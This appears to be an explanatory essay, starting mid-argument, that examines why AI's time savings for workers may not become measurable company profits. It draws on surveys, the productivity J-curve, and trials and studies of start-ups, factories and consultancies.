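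But the correlation could be near zero even if companies benefited. Suppose one worker uses AI to write the usual 10 reports in less time and moves to another task, while a colleague works the same hours as before and writes 12. The first would say that AI saved time but didn't increase output, and the second would say the reverse. Both have become more productive, but their answers don't show a positive correlation between time saved and output.

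The Korean data also show a smaller effect on leisure than the conclusion suggests. Among AI users, the share of time at work spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, about a third of the 3.8 percent of working time they saved. And 36 percent of users said their output had fallen, many because they were not yet used to the tools. These users would lower the company's productivity for reasons unrelated to leisure.

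Some employers don't intend to turn saved time into more output. In a separate Workday survey of 1,700 business leaders, 45 percent said the gains from AI went into reducing employees' workload, and 32 percent said they went into producing more without hiring. The most common answer, at 53 percent, was more strategic tasks, which may take years to show results.

The estimate for the invented company depends heavily on which of these surveys is most accurate. If rework takes a sixth of the saved time, as at JetBrains, and staff use 85 percent of the rest well, the company gains 2.7 percent instead of 1.1. This is close to a best case, because the Danish 85 percent is a share of people rather than of hours. Better figures on rework and spare time would therefore help more in estimating companies' gains than another experiment on how quickly AI writes a letter.

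### Cheaper AI and larger bills

When GPT-4 launched in 2023, companies paid $60 per million tokens of output. A model of similar ability now costs a fraction of that, but Estrada reports that companies' AI bills keep rising. If the price falls by 80 percent and use grows tenfold, the bill doubles.

Agents are a large part of the reason, because one agent may read and rewrite a whole collection of code several times before it finishes. At a McKinsey online session that Estrada covered, senior partner Lari Hämäläinen said that the same task can cost up to 30 times more on one run than on another. This variation makes budgeting hard. *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. It also quotes an Nvidia vice president whose team spends far more on computing than on employees, though the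 team does deep learning research and is hardly typical.

Spending more on AI adds little measurable output. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks in the summer of 2026. In weeks when an engineer used twice their usual number of tokens, they made only about 10 percent more commits than usual. At that rate, ten times the tokens would go with about 35 percent more commits.

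These engineers chose how much to use the agents, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if JetBrains cut or raised their budgets. Counting commits also leaves out much of what agents do. In 89 percent of the survey's evaluations of coding agents, technical staff had used the agent for something other than coding, such as data analysis or planning. When asked in the survey what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59 percent mentioned experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value, and some of that work never will.

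Companies can make the waste worse by rewarding AI use. Agarwal and colleagues describe minimum spending targets at Salesforce and a dashboard at Meta on which employees competed to use the most tokens. An employee who runs an agent only to climb such a ranking adds to the company's bill without producing anything useful.

Hämäläinen offers a rule of thumb for when an agent is worth using. Suppose a person needs an hour to do a task and six minutes to check an agent's attempt. If the agent succeeds with probability *a*, each attempt saves 60*a* minutes of work on average and takes six to check, so the agent saves time overall if it succeeds more than 10 percent of the time. The rule leaves out the price of the tokens and holds only if the person notices every failure. At a success rate near 10 percent, about nine out of ten attempts fail, so even a modest charge per attempt could outweigh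 the time saved.

AI providers also take part of the gain. According to Hämäläinen, they are keeping some of the savings from cheaper computing as higher margins.

### Customers, pay and quality

Rework, idle time at a bottleneck and pointless use of tokens destroy part of the gain, but some of it may survive and benefit other people without raising the company's profit. Customers gain if companies compete on price. If the invented company has annual revenue of $200 million, it could cut prices by less than half a percent, which few customers would notice, and still give them $900,000 a year. That is as much as it would save by using the 1.1 percent to shrink its payroll.

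A price cut also hides the gain if productivity is measured as sales per hour, because the company may do more work for the same revenue. National statisticians adjust output for price changes, so they could still detect the gain if many companies passed it on to customers through lower prices. There is little direct evidence of how far AI has lowered prices, so this explanation is possible but not established.

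Employees could receive the gain as higher pay, but the Danish earnings records show no such effect on average, and the 2025 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's study describes the link from productivity gains to wages as weak. The exception is a small group of chatbot users who moved to a new occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but they may have moved for reasons other than chatbot use, and there are too few of them to change the average.

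Workers more likely take the gains as leisure and easier work. In the Korean survey, workers who saved more time also reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even after the researchers allowed for changes in output. A company may benefit indirectly if satisfied employees stay longer, but the employees get most of the value, and neither EBIT nor output per hour includes it.

AI doesn't make work easier for everyone. At JetBrains, 51 percent of technical staff who used the agents said the agents had lowered the mental effort of their work, and 31 percent said the agents had raised it. In BCG's survey, 41 percent of regular users reported more mental strain.

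Gains in quality are harder to trace. If AI helps an insurance clerk write clearer letters, customers get better service, but the firm's sales rise only if it charges more, wins new customers or loses fewer old ones. JetBrains employees also used agents for work they would not otherwise have done, such as fixing a bug in code they had never seen before. Only one of their 44 useful descriptions of such work was of something that would have happened anyway, but more slowly. This benefit would not show up in a survey about saved time, or in sales until the work led to something customers paid for.

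### What the company could see in its accounts

Suppose the invented company spends 40 percent of its revenue, or $80 million, on staff and has an EBIT of 10 percent of revenue, or $20 million. If it cut its payroll by the full 1.1 percent, it would save $900,000 a year and raise EBIT by 4.5 percent, before paying for AI. That is just short of the 5 percent of EBIT that McKinsey requires of an AI high performer. If it could cut its payroll by 3.75 percent, to match all the hours saved, EBIT would rise by 15 percent.

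The 450 useful hours a week equal about 11 full-time jobs, but the company couldn't simply cut 11 jobs from its payroll, because the hours are spread across 500 people who each have less than an hour to spare. It would have to move tasks between them before it could do without anyone. Davenport writes that employers hardly ever cut staff in proportion to saved time, partly because they don't trust their own measurements. In Denmark, employment and wage bills changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces.

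The cost of AI can then use up much of the remaining saving. A saving of $900,000 a year is $150 a month for each of 500 users. A $30 monthly subscription would use up a fifth of that, and heavy use of agents could easily use up all of it.

Even the full $900,000 would be hard to find in the accounts, because a 1 percent change in revenue with no change in costs moves EBIT by $2 million. The AI bill, however, is an exact amount on an invoice, so a finance chief who looks only at the accounts will see the cost of AI more clearly than its benefit.

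The company is more likely to detect a gain in a single department. If AI helped its support agents resolve 15 percent more issues per hour, as at the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the department's records would probably show it. Davenport points out that few organisations measured how long tasks took before AI, and that controlled experiments are rare outside universities. A company could run one cheaply by giving a new tool to half of its teams a few months before the others. It could then compare how much finished work each group delivers per hour, including the hours that other departments spend correcting it.

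## Would redesigning work turn workers' gains into company gains?

In the invented company with a 40,000-hour week, AI left 85 percent of the hours unchanged. Workflow redesign is meant to change those hours too, for example by removing steps or combining jobs. In McKinsey's version, which Tinkoff and colleagues describe in their survey report, business leaders rethink a whole process and decide how roles and staffing should change. Senior managers take responsibility for the AI projects, and the company measures what each project achieves.

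*How to Move from AI Experimentation to AI Transformation* (Dutt, Rapoport and colleagues, 2026) describes how a manufacturer it calls FabricationCo redesigned its process for quoting prices. Design engineers used to spend several hours on an initial design for every quote, even for jobs the company was unlikely to win. Now people who aren't designers use AI to estimate the cost in about 20 minutes, and the engineers prepare full designs only for the more promising jobs. According to Business Data Solutions' 2026 summary of the article, the company's win rate on bids rose by 10 percentage points within three months, and it expects about $30 million in extra profit.

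If FabricationCo had given its engineers a faster design tool and changed nothing else, they would still have been designing products for customers who never ordered. But some of the benefit may have little to do with AI, because the company could have stopped preparing full designs for bids it was unlikely to win years ago.

Dutt and Rapoport work for Bain and their co-authors work for OpenAI, and both firms profit when companies follow the article's advice. The article warns of a "micro-productivity trap", in which people finish tasks faster but the rest of the process still depends on manual handoffs, old software or unwritten knowledge. It reports that Bain clients who escaped the trap raised their EBITDA (operating profit before depreciation and amortisation) by 10 to 25 percent. It doesn't compare them with similar companies, so readers cannot tell how much of that rise came from redesign.

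McKinsey itself is another example. According to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*, the firm's back office produced 10 percent more with 25 percent fewer people, which would be 47 percent more per person. It is unclear how McKinsey measures back-office output, and some of the work may have moved to client-facing staff, whose numbers grew by 25 percent. The firm also says it saved 1.5 million hours of searching and summarising in a year. That is less than 40 hours for each of its 40,000 consultants, or about 2 percent of a working year.

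Even consultants who sell redesign don't have a reliable method for it. In McKinsey's podcast episode *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, the firm's Brooke Weddle talks about creating a playbook for rethinking workflows. "What's that methodology?" she asks. "I don't think we know yet." Erik Brynjolfsson, the guest, agrees.

### What high performers do differently

Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's AI high performers said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, up from 55 percent a year earlier. One-quarter of other respondents at organisations that use AI said their organisation had done so. High performers were also 3.3 times as likely as the others to want AI to transform their business within three years. About 80 percent of each group use AI to become more efficient, but most high performers also use it to pursue growth or innovation.

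These percentages make redesign look more reliable than it is, because high performers are so rare. The comparison included 92 of them and 1,429 other respondents. Without the survey's weighting, about 68 high performers and 357 others had redesigned workflows. So about 16 percent of respondents whose organisations had redesigned workflows were high performers, compared with 2 percent of the rest. That is a big difference, but five out of six organisations that redesigned still did not reach McKinsey's threshold. Some of them may have made profits from AI that fell below it.

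The difference doesn't show that redesign caused the profits. A well-run company is more likely to reorganise successfully and also more likely to earn money from any new technology. High performers were twice as likely as others to report committed senior leaders, and more than twice as likely to spend over 15 percent of their technology budget on AI. The survey can't isolate the effect of any one practice, because it included only 92 high performers and they tend to do many of these things at once. Profit may also come first, since a company with money to spare can afford to reorganise.

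Another problem is that the same person reports both the redesign and its effect on profit. A manager whose project succeeded may see the change as "fundamental" in hindsight, while one whose project failed might describe a similar change as a pilot.

Such comparisons can mislead, as research on AI adoption shows. French companies that use AI are more productive than others, but mostly because productive companies are more likely to adopt it, according to a study cited in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). The exception was companies that develop their own AI, whose higher productivity was not mostly explained this way.

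Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. This finding agrees with McKinsey's survey but has some of the same weaknesses. The interviewees judged the value themselves, and all their companies were Anthropic customers.

### Factories and electric motors

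The best-known argument for redesign comes from the history of electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. Managers had to place machines where the shaft could drive them, even if that meant moving materials back and forth across the building. When electricity arrived, many factories replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft. They used energy more efficiently, but the work hardly changed.

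The larger gains came when factories gave machines their own small motors. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, and a breakdown in one place no longer stopped the whole line. The economic historian Paul David used this history in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers had not yet made the economy more productive. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electrification did not noticeably speed up productivity growth in American manufacturing until the 1920s.

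McKinsey now uses the same comparison for AI. An employee who drafts reports faster but sends them through the same chain of approvals is like the large motor attached to the old shaft.

The comparison shows that a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity, but not that AI will follow the same path. Companies can add AI to the computers they already own, whereas many factories had to wait until their old buildings and machines wore out. That could make redesign much faster this time. But AI is less predictable than an electric motor, and someone has to catch its mistakes. AI models also improve so quickly that a process built around the weaknesses of this year's model may be out of date next year.

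The comparison with electricity is also subject to selection bias. People choose electricity because it succeeded, and they seldom compare AI with inventions that companies reorganised around and later abandoned.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this history into a theory of how productivity figures change while companies reorganise. They call it the *productivity J-curve* because measured productivity first dips and then rises above its starting point, like the letter J.

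The dip occurs because companies invest in things that accounts and national statistics mostly don't count as assets, such as new procedures and trained staff. Suppose the invented claims firm from earlier spends a tenth of its staff's time for a year redesigning how it handles claims. It processes 1,000 fewer claims that year and loses $200,000 in sales. The new process then lets the same staff handle 6 percent more claims than before. For simplicity, the firm's purchases stay at $400,000, and the new process is worth the $200,000 in sales that the firm gave up to build it.

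| | Before | Year of redesign | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Claims processed | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,600 |
| Value added in the accounts | $1,600,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,720,000 |
| Value of the new process built that year | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Measured value added per hour | $80 | $70 | $86 |
| Value added per hour, counting the new process | $80 | $80 | $86 |

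In the year of the redesign, measured productivity falls by 12.5 percent, although the staff produce as much as before. Part of their output is a better process, which the accounts leave out. From the next year, the process brings in an extra $120,000 a year, so the firm recovers its $200,000 in 20 months.

Measured total factor productivity is then too high, because the new process is a kind of capital that nobody has counted. The extra $120,000 looks like pure efficiency, but part of it is the return on a year of investment.

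The theory could explain why many companies have gained little from AI so far. But a firm whose redesign will fail goes through the same dip in the first year, so disappointing figures are not evidence that gains will follow. The theory also applies only to companies investing heavily in reorganisation. Three-quarters of McKinsey's ordinary respondents had not fundamentally redesigned any workflows, so they may not have started along the curve.

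### American factories that adopted AI

Brynjolfsson helped to test the idea on American manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which combined Census Bureau surveys with official records of factories' output, staff and equipment. The surveys covered 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly machine vision, forecasting and similar systems.

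In 2021, factories whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity than otherwise similar factories. In separate data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms, the researchers compared each firm's performance in 2017 with its own in 2012, and found that the same difference in AI use was associated with a loss of about 2 percent.

The researchers also used an instrumental variable, the method that Aldasoro and colleagues applied to European companies. They predicted a factory's use of AI from whether its manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. This gave a loss of 44 percent, but only for the factories whose use of AI depended on that expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. The corresponding fall in profit would wipe out the average factory's earnings. The result supports the idea that there is a dip, but the estimated size is hard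 to believe.

Firms that were using AI by 2017 grew faster in sales, employment and labour productivity from then until 2021. Among younger factories, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2 percent more growth in labour productivity over the four years. However, the comparison includes only firms that survived until 2021, so it overstates the average gain if AI contributed to the failure of some others.

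These results fit the J shape, but the dip was mostly real. Factories that used more AI had more half-finished goods on hand, which bad accounting can't explain. The extra goods suggest that production was running less smoothly.

The losses were concentrated in older factories, and McElheran and colleagues trace about half of these losses to managers giving up structured practices that had worked well, such as monitoring production against clear targets. This is a warning for anyone who sells redesign, because a company can lose good habits when it changes how it works. The study compares factories by how much AI they used, so it can't show whether those that reorganised more did better.

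### An experiment with start-ups

The strongest evidence for redesign comes from a randomised trial of 515 start-ups in a programme at the business school INSEAD, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026). Buteau, a blogger who summarised the paper, says all the start-ups received about $25,000 worth of computing credits and AI tools, and three hours of technical training a week.

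The two groups differed only in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 start-ups in the control group studied ordinary business cases, for example on how to identify customers. The other 255 studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI. One of those companies was FazeShift, which automates the collection of unpaid invoices. Nielsen explains in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that this job used to take eight steps, with clerks copying information between programs. FazeShift's AI runs the whole sequence, and people deal only with the exceptions.

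By the end of the programme, start-ups that studied the AI cases had found 8.8 uses for AI on average, compared with 6.1 in the control group. They completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to have paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, but they wanted no more staff than the control group and sought 39.5 percent less outside investment.

The start-ups were randomly assigned to see the AI cases or not, so better management can't explain the difference between the groups, though it might explain the one in McKinsey's survey. Access to AI can't explain it either, because both groups had the same tools. The trial is good evidence that some companies fail to profit from AI because they don't know where to use it.

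But the 1.9 is a shaky number. Only about a third of the start-ups had any revenue at the beginning, and the trial lasted ten weeks. The most successful tenth had the largest revenue gains, so the typical start-up probably gained much less. One participant went from no revenue to $40,000 with four customers, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*. A few successes like that can change the average a lot when most companies sell very little.

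The trial also did not measure labour productivity directly. The start-ups' demand for staff did not change, but founders excited by the AI cases may have worked longer hours. The trial's registration, Kim, Kim and Koning's *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), describes the treatment as both knowledge about AI and encouragement to use it, so enthusiasm could explain some of the effect.

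Nielsen writes that start-ups that redesigned their workflows earned 90 percent more than those that used AI mainly to speed up tasks. This claims more than the experiment showed, because the researchers randomly assigned the case studies, not the redesign. Some start-ups that were given the case studies may have changed little about their workflows, and the cases may have helped others in other ways, such as by giving them a better idea for a product.

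The trial is even weaker evidence about a company with thousands of employees. The median start-up had four people, who could change how they worked in an afternoon. In *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, Nordqvist (2026) warns against treating the results as a forecast for established businesses. The additional tasks were mostly internal, such as building products and writing code, while work with customers and investors did not increase. The gains may therefore be another example of AI being further ahead in software than in other work.

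An earlier experiment with small businesses in Kenya shows how much depends on what a company decides to change. Entrepreneurs given an AI business adviser earned no more on average than those without one, according to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI. Revenue rose by 15 to 18 percent at businesses that had been doing well and fell by 9 to 10 percent at those that had been doing badly. The stronger entrepreneurs acted on advice that suited their business, while the weaker ones followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices.

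Redesign probably helps some companies turn workers' gains into company gains, but nobody has shown how often it works in large, established ones. A company could test whether it works there as it introduces a new process. FabricationCo began with regions that were strategically important and willing to go first. If it had chosen the first regions at random, it could have compared them with the rest and learned how much the new process was worth.

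### Time, agents and new companies

Some economists expect company gains to arrive as the technology matures. Fortune (2026) describes a research brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that compares AI with the early internet. In the first half of the 1990s, employees had a powerful new tool, but many companies saw little improvement in productivity. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that Brynjolfsson believes AI has already reached the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. He was more cautious on the McKinsey podcast, where he described "early signs" in the national statistics and gains at specific companies that were not yet widespread.

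Companies are using AI more. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that among businesses that had signed up for ChatGPT by June 2025, the amount of text the AI produced grew almost fourfold by March 2026. But employees were using it for many separate tasks, such as writing and research, rather than mainly in one shared workflow. The researchers, who work for OpenAI or were paid by it, think the long-run value depends on whether this scattered use grows into something the whole organisation can do.

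Companies may need time, but time alone may not be enough. Electricity made factories more productive after four decades because they changed how they worked during that time, and a company that waits without changing anything might not see the same gains. Executives told Peck (2026, *AI's anti-change agents*) that most companies have not worked out what to do after giving staff AI tools.

AI agents could make redesign easier. If an agent can run a whole process, as FazeShift's does, a company can buy the redesigned process instead of designing its own. The company would still have to decide which cases a person should check and who is responsible for mistakes. If many cases need checking, the people checking them become the new bottleneck.

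AI companies don't seem to expect customers to redesign their work alone. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced consulting businesses to help mid-sized companies build AI into their workflows, according to *Cracking AI productivity paradox* (Rivaton, 2026). These businesses will also sell more AI, but there would be less need for consultants if agents could reorganise a company by themselves.

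Rivaton asks whether bypassing existing companies would be more effective. A new company has no old process to protect. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found that start-ups built around AI have flatter hierarchies than comparable firms but similar valuations, which they take as a sign that each employee creates more value. But a valuation reflects what investors hope a company will earn, so it is weak evidence of current productivity.

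Kim and Koning also found that these firms manage with fewer people mainly by building AI into the products they sell, rather than by adding AI tools to existing workflows. If new firms of this kind replace older ones, the economy becomes more productive even if no existing company succeeds in redesigning its work.

### How large the gains could become

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI's effect to stay small. He estimates that it will raise total factor productivity by less than 0.66 percent over ten years, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026). His method rests on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics which implies that the gain for the whole economy is roughly

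share of GDP from tasks that AI improves × average cost saving on those tasks.

If AI improved tasks that make up 5 percent of GDP and cut their cost by 13 percent, the gain would be 0.65 percent, close to Acemoglu's limit. A worker's saving on one task looks small over a whole week for the same reason.

The result depends heavily on how many tasks AI can improve. Alex Arnon and Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, think AI could affect about 10 percent of American GDP in the short run and 15 percent over two decades. With the same cost saving of 13 percent, the gain would be 1.3 percent at first and about 2 percent later. More capable agents could raise both the share of GDP affected and the cost saving.

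The formula also assumes that companies keep doing roughly the same tasks and only do some of them more cheaply. An economist who applied it to the first electric motors would have counted the energy savings but missed the gains from rearranging the factory. Supporters of redesign expect AI to bring similar gains from reorganizing work, and Acemoglu's estimate largely leaves these out. So far, the best evidence that such gains exist comes from start-ups with about four employees.
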